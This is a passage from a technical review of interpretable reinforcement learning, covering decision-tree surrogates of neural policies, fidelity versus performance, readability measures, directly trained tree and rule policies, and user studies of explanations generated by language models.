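In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted decision trees to two controllers that drive simulated cars around tracks with junctions. They had written both controllers by hand, so they knew what the trees should recover. One controller was a tree with 39 leaves, while the other contained a formula that no finite tree can copy exactly. They grew very large trees, pruned them in stages, and then used trees of several sizes to drive the cars.

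Bewley and colleagues' experiment shows that a tree can become a more accurate copy of a driving controller without becoming a safer driver. According to Bewley, the largest trees were over 99.9% accurate on unseen data, but medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees with fewer leaves drive more smoothly because they change the car's acceleration less often. The evidence for "twice as good" is thin, because they counted collisions and traffic standstills over 100 runs, and for the controller that was itself a tree, most of the pruned trees averaged only one or two of these failures.

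Larger gaps appear in work on SILVER, a method that builds surrogates from Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much one feature contributes to the network's output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend the method to games with many actions:

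1. They compute the Shapley values of 16 features for each state that the teacher visits.
2. They sort these sets of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, they find a state about equally far from both centres.
4. They ask the teacher for its action in each of these states, and fit a tree or another simple model to the answers.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form only 36 pairs, so the surrogate learns from 36 states. Road Runner has 18 actions, which form 153 pairs. Low fidelity isn't surprising with so few examples.

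A follow-up, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), fits the surrogates to all the states from the teacher's recorded games instead of selecting states this way. The table shows two results from each paper. PPO and DQN are the algorithms that trained the teachers. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

| Method | Game and teacher | Surrogate | Fidelity | Performance |
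|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVER | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably worse than the teacher |
| SILVER | Road Runner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly better than the teacher |
| ReShap | Lunar Lander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the teacher's return |
| ReShap | Lunar Lander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the teacher's return |

In Lunar Lander, the surrogate that agreed less with the teacher achieved more than four times the return of the other. The 198.4% may be less impressive than it looks, because this teacher was one of the weaker agents and a modest gain in points can double a low return. Neither surrogate copies the teacher closely. At 78% agreement, assuming each step is independent, the chance of matching the teacher for ten steps in a row is about 8%.

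Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is right if the surrogate will fly the lander. If it is meant to explain the teacher, the two models should be ranked the other way round, because a model that earns twice the teacher's return must behave differently from the policy it is supposed to explain.

Their results also show that fidelity can be high for trivial reasons. In Ms. Pac-Man, a teacher trained with a third algorithm, A2C, chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded frames. Its surrogate tree has a single leaf, and any surrogate can reach 100% fidelity by always choosing that action. Fidelity scores therefore need a baseline, such as a model that always picks the teacher's most common action. If a teacher leaves the paddle still in 95% of frames, a surrogate with 95% fidelity may have learned nothing about when to move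 it.

How a surrogate represents actions matters too. Qian and colleagues also tried linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. In Lunar Lander, the left engine is action 1, the main engine is 2 and the right engine is 3, so a state halfway between "left" and "right" is assigned "main". With the PPO teacher, the linear regression surrogate crashed the lander and its return was −258.1% of the teacher's, whereas logistic regression achieved 99.1% of the teacher's return.

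### Equal actions do not prove equal reasons

A surrogate could choose the teacher's action in every state and still choose it for a different reason. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for policies that behave identically but differ inside. They computed an optimal policy for a small environment and trained several networks to copy it, varying only the random starting weights. For each network, a program went through every state the network could reach, recorded the network's action, and calculated the probabilities of what would follow. This check is stronger than comparing sample games because it covers every possible course of events.

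Some of the networks behaved identically in this sense but differed in which features affected their outputs most. These feature rankings come from a kind of saliency map, so they are weak evidence about reasons. Changing the environment gives better evidence. Gross and colleagues found that a group of these networks, deciding together, could cope with changes better than a single one, so the networks must not all have acted alike in the new conditions. A perfect match in one environment therefore doesn't establish what a policy will do in another.

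A surrogate's reasons can differ from its teacher's because of the variables it has to work with. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues was trained to imitate a DQN agent but had no variable for the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues later found Pong agents, including DQN agents, that followed the opponent's paddle. If the tree's teacher did the same, the tree would have replaced this habit with rules about the ball, which is almost always at the same height as that paddle, and could still have scored a perfect 21.

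This is an inference from two separate papers. Neither group tested that particular network for the shortcut, and it may have followed the ball. But the tree could not have revealed the shortcut, because it doesn't receive the opponent's position. Researchers could test for it by hiding the opponent and measuring fidelity again. The tree would keep following the ball, while a network that relied on the opponent would start choosing different actions.

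A missing feature is easier to notice when no other feature can substitute for it. Bewley and colleagues gave one of their driving trees the distance, direction and movement of nearby cars but no information about junctions. The tree was less accurate than the others and could not drive, even though its features sound reasonable. In Pong, the ball substitutes so well for the opponent's paddle that leaving the paddle out hardly affects fidelity.

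Even with the missing feature added, the fitting algorithm may choose a feature the network doesn't use. When two features almost always rise and fall together, it picks whichever separates the recorded actions slightly better. Delfosse and colleagues therefore needed altered games to confirm what their tree suggested.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should not use surrogates to explain opaque models when the decisions matter. An imperfect surrogate is misleading. If it agrees with the original model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. If it matched the original perfectly, people could use it instead.

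Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. The linear model could then predict COMPAS's outputs well but misrepresent how COMPAS produces them. A surrogate for a Pong policy could similarly misrepresent whether the policy relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle.

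The argument about imperfect surrogates is weaker for agents because, if the network is available, a computer can run it and the surrogate in the same state and withhold the explanation whenever they choose different actions. With 90% fidelity, users would get no explanation in a tenth of states, but they would not get one for an action that the network didn't choose. Bewley similarly argues that researchers should show a surrogate's uncertainties instead of hiding them. But comparing actions can't detect when the surrogate chooses the same action as the network for a different reason, so Rudin's COMPAS example is a stronger objection than the 10% error rate.

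The argument about perfect surrogates assumes that the copy is readable. Kohler and colleagues point out that people can always look up the rules behind a deep tree's action, but can't realistically work through such a tree themselves. A perfect copy with thousands of nodes might be worth using in place of the network because software can check it, but it would explain little. People might understand more from a small tree that covers only the most common situations, as long as they know where it stops being valid.

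Rudin prefers building a readable model from the start, and says that approximations should be called "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would suit most of the surrogates here, since they summarise what the teacher does in the states where someone has compared the two. Building a readable agent directly is often harder than building a readable classifier, because a tree doesn't have the smooth loss function that the usual training methods need. Bewley therefore recommends using a network to produce a tree and then discarding the network. This fits Rudin's preference, because the tree that people read also makes the decisions.

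### When a proof carries over to the teacher

Bewley criticises Bastani and colleagues for analysing their trees to prove properties of the network. That isn't quite fair, because they present their proofs as proofs about the trees, but a reader could easily make the mistake Bewley describes.

A proof about how the surrogate plays also applies to the teacher if both choose the same action in every state that the surrogate can reach from the permitted starting states. They then play the same games, so if the surrogate never loses, neither does the teacher. The agreement has to be complete, because a single disagreement may lead to a state that the proof doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues could check every reachable state because their environments were small. In environments that small, however, the same program can verify the network directly, without the surrogate.

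If the agreement is only approximate, a weaker statement is possible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the teacher's states in which the two disagree, averaged over games of $T$ steps. The chance of at least one disagreement in a game is at most $T\varepsilon$, and until then the games are the same. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{teacher fails}) \le \Pr(\text{surrogate fails}) + T\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$, the last term is 2, so the bound rules out no outcome. The trees for the drone team matched their networks in 97.9% of decisions. At that rate, the term passes 1 after 48 decisions, even for a single drone.

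Even very high fidelity has limited value. If researchers run 10,000 games and the tree and the network never disagree, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of games contain a disagreement. If they have also proved that the tree never loses, the same bound applies to the share of games the network loses. But they could have reached that bound without a tree, by watching the network play 10,000 games without losing.

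Proofs of robustness are even harder to transfer from the tree to the network, because they concern states near the ones that the agent visits. In five random states, the Atari Pong tree kept its action as long as no feature changed by more than a certain limit, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 units across the states. The tree's teacher network receives images instead of these features, so the result doesn't guarantee that the network would keep its action if a few pixels changed.

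A failure in the surrogate is easier to use, because researchers can put the network in the same state and check whether it fails too. The toy Pong network could handle the position from which its tree lost. If the network had also lost, the tree would have led the researchers to a real fault in the network.

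## How much performance and readability must be given up?

A larger surrogate usually copies its teacher better but is harder to read. The performance lost by using a readable policy depends mainly on the task. It also depends on the method, because training a readable policy directly can avoid some of the losses from copying a network.

### Thousands of small policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies. Around 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games described as lists of objects. They compared linear policies, very small neural networks, ordinary decision trees, and oblique trees, whose tests combine several features.

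In classic control, the small policies almost always matched their teachers. In MuJoCo and Atari they fell short on average, even with the best copying method. No type of policy was best everywhere, as networks tended to earn the most reward in classic control and trees in Atari. The best trade-off between reward and readability was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

Simpler policies sometimes performed as well as complex ones, or better. In Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only the simpler policies solved the game. But no policy solved Seaquest, where a state has 180 features, compared with 20 in Pong and 17 in half-cheetah. The number of features was also the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, though this is a rough guide because it is based on only 16 tasks.

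### Measuring readability without readers

The 40,000 policies were too many for people to read, so Kohler and colleagues used a computer to measure two proxies for simulatability. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action to represent the effort of working out one action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it.

They first "unfolded" each policy, which means rewriting it as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. Otherwise the software handles whole lists of numbers at once, and policies of the same type get almost the same scores however large they are. One unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car computes three numbers from the position $x$ and velocity $v$:

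$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

It then takes the action with the highest number. At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the numbers are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02 instead, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. So at this position, the car pushes in the direction it is already moving. Choosing an action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

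Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by running time, but when it was measured by size, networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's (2016) argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that simple types of model are not always easier to understand than neural networks. For example, a linear model with very many inputs is no longer simulatable.

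The same is true of a deep tree. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, while a network with four inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has only 12 weights and 4 constants. Following one state through the tree takes ten comparisons, which is easier than the network's 12 multiplications. But reading the whole policy means taking in more than a thousand tests for the tree and only 16 numbers for the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a network with a single unit as simulatable, but not a system with too many rules.

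Counting nodes can also make a tree look harder to read than it is. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses the average number of tests per decision instead, because a tree may need a long series of tests only for a few unusual cases. If 90% of states reach a leaf after two tests and the rest after twelve, the average is three. This average depends on which states the agent visits, as fidelity does.

Running time and size are reasonable measures for comparing policies of one type, but less so for comparing different types. A processor multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them, but a person takes much longer to multiply than to compare, so running time probably understates how much easier a tree is to follow by hand. Neither measure accounts for what the features mean, so the farming program that subtracts days from nitrogen would score about as well as one with sensible tests of the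 same length.

There is also little evidence that the measures match human judgement. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations, as their own running times suggest, but those studies were about classifiers. Where size favoured networks over trees, the researchers could cite Lipton in support, so almost any ranking of trees and networks would have agreed with either the user studies or Lipton. They also found that networks with better scores took less time to verify formally, which is useful to know but concerns checking by software rather than understanding by people.

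### What pruning costs

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* gives figures for individual tasks. Its trees could have up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. The table shows the average reward for six of the ten teachers and their trees.

| Task | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
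| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did almost as well as their teachers on the easy tasks, but earned only 56% of the teacher's reward on half-cheetah and 46% on the walking robot. Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah as solved at 3,000 points, but a policy can reach that score and still be far worse than the network.

In Lunar Lander, the tree scored on average 84 points higher than the teacher. The researchers suspect that the teacher was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. The teacher was also weak, with an average below 200, the usual threshold for solving the task.

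The researchers then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and tests the smaller tree. If the reward drops too far, it puts the nodes back and tries removing smaller groups, because a rarely visited node may still be essential. The table shows some of the pruning steps for a version of Lunar Lander in which engine power varies smoothly.

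| Leaves | Average reward | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the large tree's reward with 3% of its leaves. But rewards varied greatly from game to game, with standard deviations of about 90 to 170, so the apparent recovery in reward between 121 and 32 leaves may partly be luck. Anyone who picks the best-looking tree from such a series should test it again on new games.

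Even a tree with 32 leaves may be hard to understand if its tests are obscure. The researchers acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features could be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only studies with people can show whether it is.

### Why copying wastes a small tree

A tree with only a few leaves can't reproduce everything a complicated teacher does, and a copying method may keep the wrong parts. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent has to cross a slippery frozen lake, laid out as a 12 by 12 grid, without falling into holes. The teacher often passes through the right side of the grid. VIPER's small tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher there, although an agent following the tree never reached that side. The tree then had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

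One remedy is to train the original network so that it is easier to copy. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) notes that ordinary training does not reward a network for being easy for a person to simulate. *Beyond Sparsity* proposes fitting a decision tree to the network during training and penalising the network if the tree needs many tests per decision.

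Vos and Verwer instead do without copying and search for the best possible tree of a given size. Their method rests on a standard way of solving a Markov decision process with linear equations. Let $x_{s,a}$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted, and let $p_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$. The best policy maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} p(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a} \ \text{ for all } s.$$

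The condition means that the agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Vos and Verwer then add yes-or-no variables for the tree, such as "node 2 tests feature 3 against threshold 5" and "leaf 4 chooses up". If $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 when the tree chooses action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the condition

$$x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}$$

prevents the agent from taking any other action. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which combine ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices, then looks for the best tree. It also computes an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. When the two meet, the tree is provably optimal for its size.

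The researchers limited their trees to seven tests and gave the solver two hours per task. In the table, 0 is the return of random play and 1 is the best possible return without a size limit.

| Task | States | VIPER | Optimised tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
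| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The optimised trees came close to the best possible return in 8 of 13 tasks, so a readable policy often loses little performance in small environments. In a navigation task, a tree with seven tests played perfectly, whereas a tree that copied the optimal policy exactly needed 68.

The method doesn't scale well. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the solver proved its tree optimal in only seven tasks. Even tic-tac-toe required 61,239 variables, and VIPER did better on that game. The solver also needs the probability of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator.

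### Letting the agent build the tree

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) makes building the tree part of the agent's task. The policy sees only a lower and an upper bound for each feature. At every step, the agent can either act or take a small penalty to compare one feature with a threshold, which tightens a bound.

Suppose the only feature in Pong is the height of the ball relative to the paddle, scaled so that 0.5 means level. The agent starts with the bounds 0 and 1 and checks whether the height is above 0.5. If it is, the bounds become 0.5 and 1, and the agent moves up. The bounds then reset. Each comparison is a test in a tree and each move is a leaf, so following both outcomes of every comparison produces the complete tree. A neural network can learn which comparisons to make, and the tree still reproduces its policy exactly.

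Ordinary training methods need a change to work here. After each move, the agent's bounds return to 0 and 1, whether its position is good or hopeless. Topin and colleagues therefore use a second value estimate that receives the full state during training, while the policy never receives it.

In a task where making one item requires making others first, the resulting trees were about four levels deep, VIPER's were about six, and both earned almost the same reward. Another task is a road with potholes in two of its three lanes. When the tree was too shallow to dodge the potholes, it learned to stay in the lane without any, which gives 10% less reward for the same distance. VIPER still trained its tree to imitate a teacher that dodges the potholes.

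These tasks are very small. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that the enlarged task is harder to learn than the original, which limits the method to simple problems.

### Training a tree like a network

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights. A decision tree's tests are yes-or-no, so a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and gradient descent can't improve the threshold.

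Soft trees avoid this by following both branches to some degree. If the ball is 4.5 pixels above the paddle and the threshold is 4, a soft test might give one branch a weight of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the other 0.38. The action then mixes the outputs of many leaves, and most soft trees also combine several features in each test. Researchers can convert such a tree to yes-or-no tests after training, but it may then play much worse.

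In *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, Graf and Emami (2024) trained soft trees to control air conditioning and write that "interpretability and differentiability fight against each other". Overall, the cheapest controller was a three-line rule they had written by hand, which cools the house before electricity becomes expensive. It did badly in cool months, when it cooled the house unnecessarily. An ordinary deep agent did no better than the soft trees, so readability did not reduce performance here, but mostly because people already knew a good rule.

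SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, keeps the tests yes-or-no. In the example above, it rounds 0.62 to 1 and sends the state entirely down one branch. But when it computes how to change the threshold, it uses the slope of the smooth function without the rounding. The model is therefore an ordinary decision tree throughout training and needs no conversion afterwards.

Training a tree is less stable than training a network because a change to the top test can send every state down a different branch. SYMPOL therefore collects more and more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate values during training, which doesn't affect how readable the final policy is. The table shows average rewards over 25 test episodes. The copied trees come from a simplified version of VIPER.

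| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, fewer than the copied trees of depth 5. SYMPOL's trees scored the same in tests as in training, whereas the copied trees scored about three standard deviations below the networks they came from. Training the trees directly therefore avoided the loss from copying, but using a small tree still lowered the score, drastically in Lunar Lander.

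That loss may be avoidable. In the pruning study, a copied tree with 32 leaves averaged 206 on a similar version of Lunar Lander. The two studies trained their trees differently and used slightly different tasks, but the comparison suggests that small trees can land well and that SYMPOL failed to find one.

SYMPOL did better in grid worlds, where features are categories such as "wall" or "lava". In one, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the network and 0.80 for the better copied tree. In another, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. Marton and colleagues read the tree and found that the agent followed the wall and didn't look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Networks trained on the same task also failed, but nobody could have read the reason from their weights. A new tree trained with random positions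 solved the altered task.

### Networks that become rules

The neural DNF-MT model of Baugh and colleagues is a network whose units behave like "and" and "or". Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and each unit computes

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big).$$

With two weights of 6 and $\delta = 1$, $\beta$ is −6. If both inputs are true, the unit outputs $\tanh(6)$, which is almost 1. If either is false, the output is almost −1, so the unit computes "and". With $\delta = -1$, $\beta$ is 6 and the unit computes "or". A layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units can express any rule about its inputs.

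The weights can take any value during training. Afterwards, the researchers remove connections that make no difference and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, which turns each unit into a logical rule. For a corridor where one position reverses the controls, the result was "go left in position 1, otherwise go right".

Rounding the weights can change the policy. In one failed attempt, an action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition weighted 0.76 was true, which was not enough to trigger the action. After rounding, all three conditions counted equally and any one was enough, so the rules chose two actions at once. Like soft trees, this model can lose performance when researchers convert it, even without a separate teacher.

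Baugh and colleagues trained an agent 32 times to reach the end of a corridor with doors. It succeeded in 26 runs, and 25 of those produced rules that reached the end in the fewest possible steps. The researchers then changed what the agent had to do at the goal, edited a few rules, and turned the rules back into a network that succeeded without further training. In blackjack, where the extracted rules give probabilities, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi game, direct training failed, so the researchers distilled the model from an ordinary network. The converted policies still couldn't finish from about three of the 300 starting positions.

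### Keeping a network for what the rules leave out

Some skills are hard to write as rules, such as lining up a punch in Kangaroo. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, combine a set of rules with a neural network that sees the screen. If $x$ is the image and $z$ the list of objects, the probability of each action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z).$$

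Additional rules determine the weight $\beta$. In Kangaroo, they favour the network when a monkey or a falling coconut is close and the logic when nothing is nearby. A language model writes all the rules from a description of the game, and training adjusts how much each one counts. The researchers didn't tell the language model that the player can punch, to test whether the network would make up for the missing rule.

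The table's scores are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. DQN and PPO are ordinary deep agents, and NUDGE uses only logical rules.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

BlendRL clearly outperformed both kinds of agent, so adding rules can improve performance as well as readability. However, the rules already contain knowledge about the games, which DQN and PPO had to learn. When the researchers removed the enemies or the barrels, BlendRL still scored points, while PPO scored none.

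A reader of a BlendRL policy can see the rules and when they are likely to apply. But the network takes over when enemies are close, which is often when a mistake would lose the agent a life, and the only explanation then is an importance map. The policy also mixes the action probabilities from the network and the rules. For example, if the network has a weight $\beta$ of 0.3 and gives "punch" a probability of 0.9, while the rules give it 0, the agent will punch 27% of the time even though no rule includes punching.

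The network also receives the whole screen, so the agent can still use an object after it is deleted from the rules, as with a residual channel. In Seaquest, the agent relied mostly on its rules early in training. As it improved and survived long enough to meet more enemies, it relied more on the network, so the rules explained less of its play.

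## Do these explanations help people predict, correct or trust an agent?

Only tests with people can show whether an explanation helps them, whereas researchers can measure a policy's running time and program size without participants. An explanation can help in at least four ways. In Pong, it might help a person predict the paddle's next move, find out why the agent lost a point, or play better with the agent as a partner. The person might also just trust the agent more or feel more satisfied with the explanation. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, although an explanation can improve one and leave the rest unchanged or worse.

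### Why ratings are not enough

People's opinions of an explanation are the easiest thing to measure. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), researchers showed 63 people saliency maps for nine game situations, and over 89% found the maps helpful. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people gave causal graphs high average ratings for helping them understand the agents' behaviour. Neither result shows that anyone understood the agents correctly. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement may reward persuasive explanations, since people tend to favour simple ones. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers therefore call for testing what people can do with an explanation.

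One such test, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), shows that people's opinions of explanations can differ greatly from how well they perform when using them. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers gave 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

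| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the videos worked for all four goals. The reward charts did well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, which was easy to recognise because its rewards were negative. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

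People were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When they were given the text about the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. So a high rating is weak evidence that an explanation works.

### Predicting the next action

Early studies of prediction gave mixed results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves no better with object saliency maps than with plain screenshots. Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups, who saw saliency maps, bars showing an agent's predicted rewards by type, both, or neither. They scored how well people understood the agent. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither.

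How well a decision tree helps people predict an agent's actions depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people who saw a policy as a tree predicted significantly more actions correctly than those who saw it as text. But people with little computing experience predicted better with one version of the text than with the tree, and people found the text more pleasant to use.

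Qian and colleagues tested whether 50 people could follow one of their ReShap surrogates, a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. Each person received feature values for four states, worked out the tree's action in each, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The action questions measure simulatability, because answers were scored against the tree's action. Someone could get all four right without knowing anything about the neural policy or the game, because the tree's features are 16 unnamed numbers from a neural network.

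The study is also hard to interpret. The tree printed in the paper begins with a test on feature 13, but the questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so they seem to belong to a different tree. Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings but don't state an average accuracy. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree helped.

### Putting a tree's path into words

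A language model can turn a tree into text that most people find easier to read. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. They distil the agent's policy into a decision tree with DAgger.
2. For the state in question, they extract the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, which lists the tests that led to the action.
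3. They put the path into plain text and give it to a language model, together with a description of the task and some examples. The model then writes the explanation.

The main task is a search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. For example, the engineer might move east while rubble is in view. If the decision path for that move tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring first and will clear the rubble later.

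The researchers tested the explanations on 29 students. Each student watched an agent's moves, predicted the next one, read an explanation and predicted again. The language model wrote some of the explanations from the tree's path and others from recorded states and actions instead. The rest either stated the path in template sentences or were written by a human expert.

Predictions were far more accurate with the path-based explanations than with none (odds ratio 14.15). A ratio of that size would raise an even chance of being right to 93%. The odds ratio was 18.14 compared with explanations based on recorded states and 4.01 compared with the template. These pairings come from the paper's appendix, and the main text pairs the ratios and comparisons differently, but all three differences are significant either way.

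People might answer a question more accurately on a second attempt even without an explanation. That can't account for the whole result, because people also had a second attempt with the other explanations.

The researchers found no significant difference between the path-based explanations and the expert's. But this comparison depends on only 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those cases, which are too few to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

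People's preferences again didn't match what helped them. They preferred the path-based text to the template, but they liked the explanations based on recorded states about as much as the path-based text, even though those explanations were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some people admitted that the explanations based on recorded states didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they accepted them because the explanations could have been true of some other agent.

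### Does fluent text hide the surrogate's errors?

Such an explanation can be wrong because the tree misrepresents the agent or because the language model adds claims that the tree doesn't support. A reader who sees only the finished text can't detect either error.

Zhang and colleagues had an expert check GPT-4's explanations of agents with hand-written strategies, so the right explanation was known. In some states, exploring and rescuing called for the same move. When the agent was exploring in these states, GPT-4 never named the right strategy without the path, because it gave the most obvious explanation, that the agent was trying to rescue someone. With the path, it was right in 90% of cases.

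It didn't prevent more specific errors. When an exploring agent was heading for a distant room, the text gave the right strategy in 90% of 20 cases but the right destination in only 25%. A reader would have no reason to trust the stated destination less than the stated strategy.

The students also marked any statements they thought were false. Their marks had no significant connection with the statements that really were false, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimated odds ratio was 1.62 and its standard error is consistent with anything from about 0.3 to 10. Some people may well have noticed the errors, but a system shouldn't depend on its readers to catch them.

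False statements had no significant effect on how well people predicted the next move either, so prediction is a poor test of whether an explanation is true. When an agent followed a fixed route, for example, GPT-4 predicted 65% of its next moves from recorded states and actions but identified the strategy in only 5% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not describe the agent's actual reasoning. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of what their pets are thinking. This standard is reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour, but not for finding faults. If a decision tree playing Pong moves its paddle up because the opponent's paddle is higher than its own, a language model might write that the agent "moves up to intercept the ball". That sounds more sensible than the actual rule,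 and it would hide the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle, a shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues noticed by reading a tree.

Template sentences can't add claims in this way, but people disliked them and made less accurate predictions with them. One compromise would be to show the path next to the text.

Fluent wording also can't give meaning to features that have none. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain one choice made by their Ms. Pac-Man tree. The explanation was that the agent acted because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. A player couldn't tell from this whether the agent was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

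### Finding the cause of a failure

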